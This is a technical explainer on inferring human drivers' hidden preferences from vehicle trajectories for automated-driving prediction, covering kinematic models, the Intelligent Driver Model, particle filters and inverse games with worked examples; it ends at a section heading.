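# Separating shared vehicle dynamics from hidden driver preferences when inferring behaviour from trajectories

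## What a watched trajectory reveals about the car and the driver

Before an automated car changes lane or joins a freeway, its software has to predict what nearby human drivers will do. Its sensors measure the positions, headings and speeds of the surrounding vehicles, but not the drivers' intentions or each vehicle's weight, tyre condition and braking strength. A trajectory depends on all of these together. For prediction, the most important factors are usually how fast the driver wants to travel and how small a gap they will accept. In a survey of methods for learning such preferences, Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of a freeway on-ramp, where an observer could use recorded trajectories to learn the safety and speed preferences of a typical driver approaching the merge.

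Many methods separate driver from vehicle by assuming that the vehicle's equations of motion are known and are the same for every car, apart from one or two measured quantities. They then attribute the remaining variation to the driver's preferences. This often works well enough on ordinary roads, but it risks attributing to the driver whatever the equations leave out about the car.

### State, control, dynamics and cost

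The state of a vehicle, written x(t), collects the quantities that describe its motion at time t, normally position, heading and speed. The control u(t) is what the driver applies at that moment: an acceleration, through the pedals, and a steering input. The dynamics f is the rule that turns these into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The dynamics leave open which control the driver will choose. The standard assumption is that the driver acts so as to keep a total cost low:

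J = c(x(1), u(1); θ) + c(x(2), u(2); θ) + …

Here c is the cost function, and θ is the set of hidden numbers in it that represent the driver's preferences. *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) adds up costs for danger, discomfort and slow progress, each multiplied by a weight. A driver who puts a heavy weight on progress and lighter ones on safety and comfort counts as aggressive. Many authors use a reward function instead, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Either way, the observer sees the states, knows f, and wants to infer θ.

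### One set of equations for nearly every car

The simplest f in common use is the unicycle model. It treats the vehicle as a point with a heading, which can roll forward and turn but cannot slide sideways:

dX/dt = v cos ψ,  dY/dt = v sin ψ,  dψ/dt = ω,  dv/dt = a

X and Y give the position, ψ the heading and v the speed. The controls are the acceleration a and the turning rate ω. The rule f advances these equations by a small time step Δt, so the new speed, for example, is v + aΔt. It contains no terms specific to a particular vehicle.

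A unicycle can spin on the spot, which a car cannot. The kinematic bicycle model repairs this by merging the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, write it as

dX/dt = v cos(ψ + β),  dY/dt = v sin(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = (v / l_r) sin β,  dv/dt = a

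β = arctan[ tan δ · l_r / (l_f + l_r) ]

where δ is the angle of the front wheels, l_f and l_r are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, and β is the angle between the direction of travel and the long axis of the car.

The kinematic bicycle model fits nearly all cars because it contains only geometry. Almost every car steers with its front wheels and rolls on its rear ones, which leaves only two lengths to measure. Kong and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, since an engineer can move a controller from one car to another by changing those lengths. Diachuk, Easa and Bannis use the same model for a passenger car and a long-wheelbase truck in a study of low-speed parking and docking. Differences in the lengths between cars do not matter much. On a bend of 50 m radius, the equations give a front-wheel angle of about 3.3° for the Hyundai Azera that Kong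 and colleagues drove, which has a wheelbase of 2.84 m, and about 2.9° for the 2.57 m car that Hang and colleagues simulated. An observer who confuses the two cars slightly misjudges the steering angle but not the path, which the sensors have already measured.

The model achieves this generality by leaving out mass and tyre forces. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) notes that it holds only if the tyres do not slip sideways. The same kinematic equations therefore describe a van whether it is empty or fully loaded, and a car whether its tyres are new or bald.

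### What the observer gains from knowing f

An observer who knows the dynamics f can work out the driver's controls from the car's positions. Suppose a car slows from 20 to 19 m/s in half a second. Since dv/dt = a, the driver braked at 2 m/s². If the heading changes by 0.15 radians over the same half second, the turning rate is 0.3 radians per second. The observer has inferred the driver's choices, which reflect the driver's preferences, without seeing the pedal or the steering wheel. These estimates are sensitive to noise. An error of 0.1 m/s in each speed reading can shift the braking estimate by as much as 0.4 m/s², a fifth of its value.

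Combined with bounds on the controls, the same equations rule out trajectories that no driver could produce. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture Using a Kinematic Bicycle Model*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) let their planner's acceleration range from −8 to +6 m/s². Under those bounds, a car travelling at 20 m/s will be between 16 and 23 m further along after one second, whatever its driver wants. However, such bounds may not be physical limits. Kong and colleagues restricted the controller of their Azera to between −1.5 and +1 m/s², a design choice that allows far weaker braking than a passenger car can deliver. An observer who mistook those figures for physical limits would predict a range of only 19.25 to 20.5 m and would not anticipate an emergency stop.

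The observer can also use f to simulate a driver: pick a trial value of θ, search for the controls that minimise the cost, and compare the result with what the car did. A deliberately small example shows the procedure. A driver at 20 m/s looks half a second ahead and minimises

(20 + 0.5a − v_d)² + w a²

where v_d is the speed the driver wants and w is the driver's dislike of hard braking or acceleration. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 0.5(v_d − 20) / (0.25 + w). With w = 0.25, a driver who wants 18 m/s brakes at 2 m/s², which matches the braking recovered above. But a driver who wants 16 m/s and has w = 0.75 brakes at 2 m/s² as well.

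### Running the planner backwards

Inverse optimal control searches for a cost function that would make an observed trajectory optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related method in machine learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They encounter a general form of the problem with the two braking drivers, in which many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. They call this degeneracy and address it with a heuristic that favours the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives.

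A heuristic of that kind selects an answer without adding evidence, whereas observing the driver in a different state does add evidence. At 24 m/s, the driver who wants 18 m/s would brake at 6 m/s² and the driver who wants 16 m/s would brake at 4 m/s², so a second observation tells them apart. The hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would single out one value for it, which depends on which situations the data cover.

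Definitions of inverse reinforcement learning often assume that the dynamics are known. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) describe it as learning the reward function "given the dynamics of the system" and an expert's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* is less strict, listing a model of the environment as an input only "if available". For cars, the bicycle equations readily provide such a model, and the harder question is whether it is good enough.

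Psychologists have studied the same inversion as something people do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that a person who watches someone act works backwards through a model of rational planning, by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In one experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and at set points rated which goal it was heading for. The experimenters told them that the circles were aliens that could pass through gaps but not walls. In two conditions, the circle took the same route round the end of a wall and then turned towards goal B. When the wall was solid, people rated goals A and B about equally likely until the circle had passed it. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much less likely while the circle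 was still going round, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. People interpreted the same motion differently because the circle had different options, and the options also differ when an observer sees two cars follow the same line with different amounts of grip.

### Why only the driver's choices remain in the likelihood

Real drivers do not minimise anything exactly, so the usual model of a driver is a probability for each control in each state, written π(u | x; θ). Both Baker and colleagues and Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value to the agent. The probability of a whole trajectory is then a product over time steps:

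p(trajectory | θ) = p(x(1)) × ∏ π(u(t) | x(t); θ) × P(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t))

The factor π describes what the driver chose, and the transition term P describes how the car responded. Because P does not depend on θ, it is the same for every driver the observer might consider and cancels when the observer compares them. Wei and colleagues therefore omit it from their likelihood.

Suppose a calm driver would brake in some situation with probability 0.6 and a bold driver with probability 0.2, and the car had a 0.9 chance of responding to the brakes as it did. Multiplying each driver's probability by 0.9 gives 0.54 and 0.18, which have the same three-to-one ratio as 0.6 and 0.2. An observer who initially thought the two drivers equally likely should now put 75% on the calm driver. If the dynamics model f is exact, the car's response has probability 1 for any trajectory that obeys the equations.

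The cancellation removes f from only one place. The planning behind π still uses the dynamics at every step, because the value of braking now depends on where it leads. Strictly, it uses the driver's internal dynamics model, meaning what the driver believes about how the vehicle responds. Wei and colleagues give these beliefs a separate symbol and estimate them alongside the reward. They warn that reward and beliefs play complementary roles, so without some constraint an observer cannot tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs about the dynamics.

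The cancellation also fails if f depends on θ. Hang and colleagues, for example, use the same vehicle for every driver, a 1,300 kg car with fixed tyre stiffness, but build a model of the driver's steering into the equations of motion. The control is the point on the road at which the driver aims, and the front wheels follow that aim with a delay and a gain that depend on style. The delay is 0.14 seconds for an aggressive driver and 0.24 seconds for a conservative one, and the gains are 0.84 and 0.62 respectively. In this model the car's response to a given aim is evidence about the driver, so an observer would have to keep the transition term. This is a reasonable way to build a simulator, and it shows that the modeller decides what belongs in f and what belongs in θ. An estimate of "style" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the modeller assigned reaction time to f or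 to θ.

### Known to the observer, or known to everyone

"Known dynamics" can mean several things, and not all uses of f require the same one. Suppose a van can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The observing car, the automated vehicle that watches the others and plans from what it infers, has the right limit, but the van's driver rented it this morning and expects 8 m/s². The observing car can still recover the van's controls correctly from its motion, because they depend only on how the van actually moves. But a simulation of the driver's decisions that uses a limit of 5 is wrong, because the driver is planning with 8. Baker and colleagues explicitly treat their model as a special case in which the agent has complete perceptual access to the environment, so its beliefs match the truth.

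Even if the van's driver also learns the right figure, they may hesitate when a second car comes alongside at a merge, unsure whether its driver knows how poor the van's brakes are and will leave room. The other driver may know about the brakes but be unsure whether the van's driver realises that they know. Common knowledge removes both doubts. A fact is common knowledge when every agent knows it, every agent knows that every agent knows it, and so on without end. Models of interacting drivers commonly assume that f is common knowledge, because each driver's plan depends on a forecast of the other's plan, which depends in turn on a forecast of the first driver's. This assumption is far stronger than an observer needs to read a braking rate off a speed trace.

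### The same bend at two levels of boldness

A car taking a bend of 50 m radius at a steady 15 m/s has a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 225/50 = 4.5 m/s². On a flat road the tyres can supply at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. If μ is 0.9, the limit is 8.8 m/s² and the driver is using about 51% of the available grip. If worn tyres and a wet surface reduce μ to 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s² and the driver is using about 92%. The car would slide above 21 m/s in the first case and above 15.7 m/s in the second.

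The kinematic equations are the same for both drivers, because their speed, turning rate and path are identical and μ does not appear. Suppose we want to infer the share of grip a driver is content to use. An observer who assumes a μ of 0.9 for every car will record 51% for both and think the second driver is moderate. An observer who assumes 0.5 will think the first driver is a risk-taker. More footage of the same bend at the same speed does not help, because every frame fits both explanations. A harder manoeuvre would help, because a car that corners at 6 m/s² somewhere else must have a μ of at least 0.61 there. Methods from racing, where cars spend much of their time near the grip limit, can use such evidence to estimate grip separately.

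Even if we knew the true value of μ, we might not be able to tell how bold the second driver is. A driver who has not noticed the water on the road may be using 92% of the grip while intending to use about half.

### Where the kinematic model stops being accurate

Tyres begin to slip well before they lose grip, and the kinematic model becomes less accurate as they slip. In 2017 work summarised in their 2018 paper, Polack and colleagues measured when this happens. They drove a simulated car with nine degrees of freedom, including body roll, body pitch and the spin of each wheel, round curves of constant radius at increasing speeds. At each speed they compared the steering angle the simulated car needed with the angle from the kinematic model. The kinematic angle depends only on the radius, so any change in the difference with speed shows the effect of tyre forces that the model leaves out.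 They concluded that the kinematic model should be used only when sideways acceleration is below 0.5μg, half of what friction allows.

The bend above falls just outside this range. With μ at 0.9, the limit is 4.4 m/s², which the car would reach at about 14.9 m/s. With μ at 0.5, the limit is 2.5 m/s², reached at about 11 m/s. The shared equations omit the grip μ, but the range over which they hold depends on it, so an observer who does not know the grip cannot be sure the car is within that range.

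Tests on real cars suggest that the kinematic bicycle model loses accuracy gradually rather than suddenly. Kong and colleagues recorded an Azera on a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s, fed the recorded controls to the kinematic model and to a dynamic bicycle model, which adds mass and a simple linear formula for tyre force, and compared the predicted positions with the measured ones. After 0.4 seconds the average error was 0.16 m for the kinematic model and 0.13 m for the dynamic one. After 0.8 seconds the errors were 0.40 m and 0.27 m. Doubling the time step from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds cut the kinematic model's 0.40 m error to 0.33 m. Longer steps make the predicted turn too wide, but a real car also runs wide when its front tyres slip, so the two errors partly cancel.

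The same team then had a controller based on the kinematic model steer the car along a gentle sine wave. The average deviation from the path was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. Peak sideways acceleration in the faster run works out to roughly 3.6 m/s², which is within the limit Polack and colleagues give for good grip. Kong and colleagues attribute the larger deviation at the higher speed to tyre slip, although sensor noise and the controller's short horizon also contributed. They note that the car always turned wider than the controller assumed. An observer using the same equations could easily mistake that drift for the driver's preference for a wide line.

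Adding tyre forces raises the sideways acceleration at which a model becomes inaccurate, but does not remove the limit. In *Model Validity in Observers*, Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025) tested four dynamic models, but not the kinematic model, against about 45 minutes of driving in an Audi A6, with sideways accelerations up to roughly 1g. Every 0.02 seconds they reset each model to the measured state and checked its next prediction, so that errors could not accumulate. All four models did worse on runs that went beyond 0.5g. The average error in sideways speed rose from 0.020 to 0.038 m/s for the bicycle model with linear tyres, and from 0.012 to 0.018 m/s for a four-wheel model with a much more complex tyre formula.

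Ordinary driving mostly stays below these levels. Altché, Polack and de La Fortelle (2017), in *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning*, expect automated cars in normal traffic to follow smooth trajectories that place relatively low demands on the vehicle's dynamics. Sideways grip is also seldom a problem on freeways because the curves are gentle. At 30 m/s, a curve of 1,000 m radius produces a sideways acceleration of only 0.9 m/s², and with μ at 0.9 the radius would have to shrink to about 200 m before the car reached the limit of the kinematic model. However, the kinematic equations put no limit on the acceleration a, so a loaded truck that gathers speed slowly looks just like a car whose driver is in no hurry.

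## Estimating a freeway driver's hidden parameters with a car-following model

To distinguish a loaded truck from an unhurried driver, an observer needs a model that limits acceleration, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is widely used. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) proposed it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, and engineers have since used it to predict individual drivers' behaviour. The IDM describes one car following another in a single lane, so it keeps only speed and position along the road from the shared kinematic model. The follower reacts to the leader without trying to influence it, so modelling drivers who respond strategically requires a game-theoretic model.

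### Five parameters and whose they are

The IDM gives the follower's acceleration directly:

a = a_max [ 1 − (v / v_d)⁴ − (s* / s)² ]

s* = s_0 + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max b))

Here v is the follower's speed, s is the bumper-to-bumper gap, and Δv is the follower's speed minus the leader's. The first two terms in the bracket describe an empty road, where the car pulls away from rest at the maximum acceleration a_max and stops accelerating at the desired speed v_d. The third term compares the actual gap with s*, the gap the driver wants. That gap includes a minimum s_0, which the driver keeps even in standing traffic, and the distance the car travels in the time headway T. It grows when the follower is closing in on the leader, and it grows more if the driver's comfortable braking rate b is low, so a driver with a low b starts braking earlier.

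The formula has no cost function. It takes the place of the driver model π, and its parameters take the place of θ.

Time headway and minimum gap are the driver's choices. The comfortable deceleration b usually is too. Treiber and colleagues set it to 1.67 m/s², far less than a car's brakes can deliver. Desired speed v_d can reflect the vehicle as well as the driver. Treiber and colleagues suggest lowering it locally to represent an uphill stretch, because a hill limits the top speed of some vehicles, and v_d then describes the engine's limit rather than the driver's preference.

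Maximum acceleration, a_max, depends partly on the vehicle and partly on the driver. Treiber and colleagues use 0.73 m/s², at which a car takes 45 seconds to get from rest to 100 km/h. An average car can do it in 10 to 20 seconds, so this value describes everyday habit rather than the car's limit. For a loaded truck at full throttle, the same value could be a physical limit. The formula also applies a_max to braking. If a follower is too close to a leader travelling at the same speed, halving a_max halves the braking, even though a weak engine has no effect on the brakes.

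The IDM gives an acceleration of 0.40 m/s² for a car travelling at 25 m/s on an empty road if its a_max is 1.5 m/s² and its driver wants to go 27 m/s. Under the same conditions, it gives the same acceleration for a truck with an a_max of 0.77 m/s² whose driver wants to go 30 m/s. An observer who assumes an a_max of 1.5 m/s² for both vehicles will conclude that both drivers want to go 27 m/s. Including a_max in the formula helps only if the observer knows its value for each vehicle.

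Makridis, Anesiadou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* that fitting a driver model to observed accelerations captures the driver and the vehicle together. The diesel car they studied could accelerate at more than 4 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s, but at only about 1 m/s² at 30 m/s. A driver who accelerates at 1 m/s² is using less than a quarter of the car's capacity in town and all of it on a freeway. The team divide the observed acceleration by the car's capacity at that speed, then rescale the result to the range that drivers show at that speed.

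Twenty volunteers each borrowed the car for about two weeks, and together they drove more than 10,000 recorded km. Since everyone drove the same car, the differences came from the drivers and their circumstances. One driver stood out as aggressive, but the styles still overlapped. In simulated runs from rest to 30 m/s, that driver's profile was faster than the mild group's in only about 70% of cases. With only one car, the experiment could not test whether the measure makes drivers of different cars comparable. An observer on the road would also need each car's specifications, or would have to use a fleet average instead.

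### One reading, two explanations

Knowing the vehicle does not remove every ambiguity. Take a follower at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at the same speed, with a minimum gap of 2 m and an a_max of 1.5 m/s². If the driver wants 30 m/s and keeps a headway of 1.0 s, then s* is 27 m and

a = 1.5 [ 1 − (25/30)⁴ − (27/30)² ] = 1.5 (1 − 0.482 − 0.810) = −0.44 m/s²

With a headway of 1.5 s, s* rises to 39.5 m and the acceleration becomes −1.82 m/s². Braking is very sensitive to headway, so an observer who knew the desired speed could calculate the headway from the braking. But a driver with a desired speed of 27 m/s and a headway of about 0.82 s also brakes at 0.44 m/s². The first driver has a higher desired speed and the second has a shorter headway, so which of them counts as more aggressive depends on the parameter used to compare them.

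Watching for longer helps only if the situation changes. In steady following, the two speeds are equal and the acceleration is zero, so the formula reduces to

s = (s_0 + vT) / √(1 − (v / v_d)⁴)

Maximum acceleration and comfortable braking do not appear in the equation for steady following, so they cannot be estimated from steady following alone. The other three parameters all appear in that one equation, so different combinations of them can produce the same gap. For example, behind a leader at 25 m/s, a driver who prefers a speed of 30 m/s and a headway of 1.0 s settles at a gap of 37.5 m, as does a driver who prefers 27 m/s and 0.69 s.

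Wang, Delle Monache and Work (2021), in *Identifiability of car-following dynamics*, confirmed that the IDM's parameters are identifiable in theory. Perfect measurements of the gap alone are enough for almost any starting condition, but if the cars start in steady following, the leader's speed must vary. The team then simulated a leader with varying speed and searched for the two most different sets of parameters that gave almost identical gaps. The two sets were similar, with minimum gaps of 10.6 m and 8.4 m and headways of 2.79 s and 2.90 s, respectively. When the team allowed larger differences in the gap, the sets differed more. Fits to real data leave a mean squared error of at least 1 to 2 m² in the gap, and Wang and colleagues warn that noise of this order may make the parameters impossible to determine.

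### How a particle filter narrows the estimate

A particle filter handles this ambiguity by keeping many guesses alive at once. Each guess, called a particle, is a set of driver parameters. At every time step the algorithm does four things:

1. It runs the IDM with each particle's parameters to predict the car's next movement.
2. It weights each particle by how probable the observed movement would be if that particle were correct.
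3. It draws a new collection of particles in proportion to the weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.
4. It shifts some particles slightly at random, so that the collection does not settle on one guess too soon.

Suppose three particles have desired speeds and headways of 30 m/s and 1.0 s, 27 m/s and 0.82 s, and 30 m/s and 1.5 s. Real accelerations scatter around the IDM's value with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². A reading of −0.44 m/s² at the 30 m gap all but eliminates the third particle and leaves the other two at 50% each. Further readings at that gap cannot separate them. Then the leader changes lanes, and the next car ahead is 60 m away, also at 25 m/s. The IDM now gives an acceleration of 0.47 m/s² for the first particle and 0.19 m/s² for the second. One reading of 0.47 m/s² raises the first particle's probability to about 73%, and three raise it to about 95%.

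In *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction*, Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues (2020) applied this method to recorded traffic. For each driver, they estimated only the desired speed and the size of the random scatter, and assumed that both stayed constant during the few seconds of observation. The particles started on an even grid, with desired speeds 0.5 m/s apart. The recordings came from US Highway 101 (the NGSIM dataset) and German highways (the HighD dataset). For each dataset, they simulated 20 cars in each of 15 scenes for five seconds and compared the cars' final positions with the real ones.

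| Model | Position error, US 101 (m) | Position error, Germany (m) | Simulated collisions, US 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with particle filter | 5.9 | 8.0 | 0 |
| IDM with recommended values | 27.8 | 18.3 | 0 |
| IDM with one fitted set for all drivers | 7.3 | 35.1 | 0 |
| Neural network trained to imitate drivers | 10.4 | 13.6 | 53 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 | 2.4 | 113 |

Estimating each driver separately was clearly more accurate than using the recommended values. Its advantage over assuming constant speed on US 101 was small compared with the variation between scenes, and on the German highways assuming constant speed was more than three times as accurate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that fixing the headway and minimum gap may have caused these errors. In the earlier example, a filter that fixes the headway at 1.0 s estimates a desired speed of 30 m/s for the driver who wants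 27 m/s and keeps a headway of 0.82 s, and the prediction fails as soon as the gap changes.

Fixing a vehicle parameter has the same effect. For the truck described earlier, a filter that fixed a_max at the recommended 3 m/s² would estimate the driver's desired speed as 25.9 m/s, when it is actually 30 m/s.

The team do not describe setting aside separate footage for the test, so the errors may partly measure how well the model matches footage already used to fit it. The filter also took 30 seconds to process five seconds of traffic with 20 cars, which is too slow for use on the road without faster code or hardware.

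A follow-up, *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021), extended the method to eight parameters and to merging. It added a cooperation parameter, which sets how readily a driver makes room for a merging car. When 21 people tried to tell videos of real merges from simulated ones, they were right 55.71% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated traffic looks realistic, but weak evidence that the parameters are correct, since different parameters can produce the same motion.

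### What knowing the other drivers is worth

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, asked how much an observing car would gain from knowing these parameters. In their simulation, it has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway quickly, without causing any car to brake harder than 4 m/s². The other drivers follow the IDM along with a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. Under MOBIL, a driver changes lanes if the gain in acceleration is large enough, after allowing for the effect on neighbouring cars. A politeness parameter sets how much that effect counts. Each driver has eight hidden parameters, which lie between a timid and an aggressive extreme:

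| Parameter | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Time headway (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Braking the driver will impose on the car behind (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gain needed to change lanes (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

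The observing car plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many possible futures, concentrates on the actions that turn out well, carries out the best first action and plans again 0.75 seconds later. The baseline version treats every driver as normal, and the best-case version is given their true parameters. The other two versions use a particle filter. One plans as if the most likely particle were correct, while the other uses all the particles.

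In the tests where the eight parameters varied independently, the best-case planner knew their values perfectly. When it and the baseline both averaged 0.5 hard brakings per run, it reached the target lane 9.0 seconds (50%) sooner. When both averaged 10 seconds to reach the lane, it caused 0.40 (50%) fewer hard brakings per run.

Planning with the whole collection of particles closed about half the gap between the baseline and the best case, while planning with only the most likely particle barely improved on the baseline. Sunberg and colleagues explain that the simulated cars spent most of their time near their desired speeds, which made desired speed easy to estimate and the other parameters hard. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all eight parameters, both methods matched the best case, because a driver's speed then revealed the other parameters. A correlation of 0.75 between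 the parameters was enough to recover most of the loss.

The correlated version is risky because one of the eight parameters, maximum acceleration, depends partly on the vehicle. If a truck cannot exceed 27.8 m/s, a planner that infers everything from speed will class its driver as timid, expect a two-second headway and full politeness, and perhaps move into a gap that the driver does not intend to open. The fully correlated simulation could not expose this mistake because every slow vehicle in it had a timid driver.

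### Drivers who obey the planner's own model

The planner predicted the other cars with the same equations that moved them in the simulation, and it observed their positions and speeds exactly. The 50% gains therefore show the benefit of knowing the parameters of drivers who actually obey the IDM and MOBIL. Human drivers follow such equations less closely. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) fitted a simpler car-following model to recordings of automated and human-driven cars. The model reproduced the speeds of automated cars with errors below 1%, but its errors for human drivers were larger. The German highway results are another reason for caution, though that filter estimated only two parameters and might have done better with more.

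Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested part of the assumption. With an improved planner and a 1 km limit for reaching the lane, estimating the drivers' parameters typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%, compared with not estimating them. They then gave the planner an inaccurate model of the driver population. Performance fell significantly when drivers varied more widely than modelled, but hardly suffered when they varied less. Errors in the modelled correlations between parameters did not cause a sudden drop either.

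Sunberg and Kochenderfer advise starting with a wide range of possible drivers. However, their tests changed only the parameter values, not the equations, so the results do not show what happens when a driver behaves in a way that no setting of the Intelligent Driver Model can reproduce. The researchers themselves call the driver model the study's primary weakness.

### Calibration since 2025

Recent studies of recorded traffic give reason to doubt that a driver has one fixed set of parameters. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, point out that a driver closing in on a slower car might brake gently, hold speed or accelerate to change lanes. A single set of IDM parameters averages over these responses, and several sets may fit the data equally well. Their model lets the driver switch between modes, each with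 its own IDM parameters, and tracks the surrounding traffic as a separate hidden variable. Applied to the HighD recordings, it distinguished modes such as aggressive acceleration and steady following. A driver who spends a few seconds in an aggressive mode is not necessarily aggressive in general, so an observer with short footage should be cautious about inferring long-term traits. The model also treats maximum acceleration as a driver parameter in every mode, so its estimates still mix the vehicle's contribution with the driver's.

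A close fit does not guarantee meaningful parameters. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) recalibrated several models on congested traffic, including the older Gipps model, which also has a desired speed and a maximum braking rate. Recalibration improved the fit, but it lowered the Gipps model's desired speed from 41.9 to 12.5 m/s and raised its maximum braking rate from 2.6 to 10 m/s². The low desired speed probably reflects the congestion more than drivers' preferences, and the braking rate exceeds even the 8.8 m/s² limit for good grip.

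One response is to estimate fewer parameters. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) holds five IDM parameters constant and lets only time headway differ between drivers. This removes the ambiguity between desired speed and headway by assumption, but any other difference between drivers or vehicles can then distort the headway estimate. If the observer fixes desired speed at 30 m/s in the earlier example, the driver who keeps a headway of 0.82 s appears to keep 1.0 s.

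*Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) uses a less rigid, hierarchical model, in which each driver has separate parameters drawn from a shared population distribution. When there is little footage of a driver, the estimate stays close to what is typical of the population, and more informative footage can move it away. Most calibration still uses versions of the model without random variation, according to the survey *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), which lists identifiability and noise among the obstacles to better calibration.

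A parameter that is hard to estimate from trajectories can still have the largest effect on predictions. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) found that recorded trajectories only weakly determined desired speed when the fitting procedure already had each car's end point and arrival time. Desired speed had the dominant effect in prediction, where that information was missing.

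## Inferring speed, lane and aggressiveness with inverse games

Drivers at a merge respond to each other, whereas in the Intelligent Driver Model only the following car responds to the one ahead. When a car edges towards a gap, the driver behind may slow down or close the gap. Many planners predict the other cars' paths, then plan around them as if they were moving obstacles. In dense traffic, such a planner may find no safe path because its predictions don't include other drivers making room for it. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

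Game-theoretic planning calculates all the drivers' plans together, so it needs every driver's preferences, which the observing car has to infer from how the other cars move. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) showed in simulation that a car can do this while driving. It estimates each nearby driver's desired speed, desired lane and aggressiveness. The method uses the same unicycle model for every car, so it attributes all differences in behaviour to these three parameters.

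### Games and inverse games

In a dynamic game, each player chooses a sequence of controls, and each player's cost depends on how everyone moves. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can lower their cost by changing only their own plan. When players share constraints, such as avoiding collisions, each player's plan also limits the plans available to the others, and the solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium.

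For example, suppose two cars are converging and need 4 m more space between them. Driver 1, who is slightly ahead, can speed up to provide x_1 metres of it, and driver 2 can slow down to provide x_2 metres. Each driver i minimises

½ x_i² + ½ γ_i (4 − x_1 − x_2)²

The first term is the driver's effort. The second penalises the remaining shortfall, and its weight γ is low for an aggressive driver, who does not mind a tight gap. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each driver provides γ times the remaining shortfall. If γ is 0.5 for driver 1 and 1 for driver 2, they provide 0.8 m and 1.6 m, and the gap stays 1.6 m short.

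An inverse game infers drivers' preferences from their motion. An observer who sees the drivers provide 0.8 m and 1.6 m divides each distance by the shortfall of 1.6 m and recovers γ values of 0.5 and 1. This works only if the model of the vehicles is right. Suppose driver 1 has a γ of 1 and would like to provide more than 0.8 m, but is in a loaded truck whose engine can provide only that much in the time available. Driver 2 still provides 1.6 m, so the motion is the same as before. An observer who assumes that both vehicles have the same capabilities will estimate the truck driver's γ as 0.5, half its true value.

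### The cost function in LUCIDGames

The full cost function follows the same pattern, with a preferred speed and lane added. Each driver minimises

J = Σ [ ½ (x(t) − x_d)ᵀ Q (x(t) − x_d) + ½ u(t)ᵀ R u(t) ]

  + ½ (x(N) − x_d)ᵀ Q_f (x(N) − x_d)

  + γ Σ Σ max(0, D − d(t))²

The first sum runs over the time steps up to N − 1, and x_d is the state the driver wants to be in, including their desired speed and sideways position on the road. The matrix Q sets how much the driver dislikes being away from that state, and R sets how much they dislike accelerating and turning. The second line applies the same kind of penalty to the final state, with its own matrix Q_f. The last line adds a penalty for being close to each other car at each time step, where d(t) is the distance to that car and D is the distance below which the penalty applies. If D is 10 m, a car 8 m away adds 4γ to the cost and a car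 12 m away adds nothing. The published formula swaps D and d(t), which would penalise cars for being far apart, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.

The observing car estimates the desired speed, the desired lane and γ, and takes the matrices and D as known. The fixed values affect the estimate of γ because behaviour depends only on the relative sizes of the cost terms, so doubling a driver's whole cost function changes nothing. In the example with two converging cars, a driver who dislikes effort twice as much as the observer assumes behaves exactly like one with half the γ. The observer would therefore mistake a strong dislike of accelerating for aggressiveness.

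### Updating the estimate with sigma points

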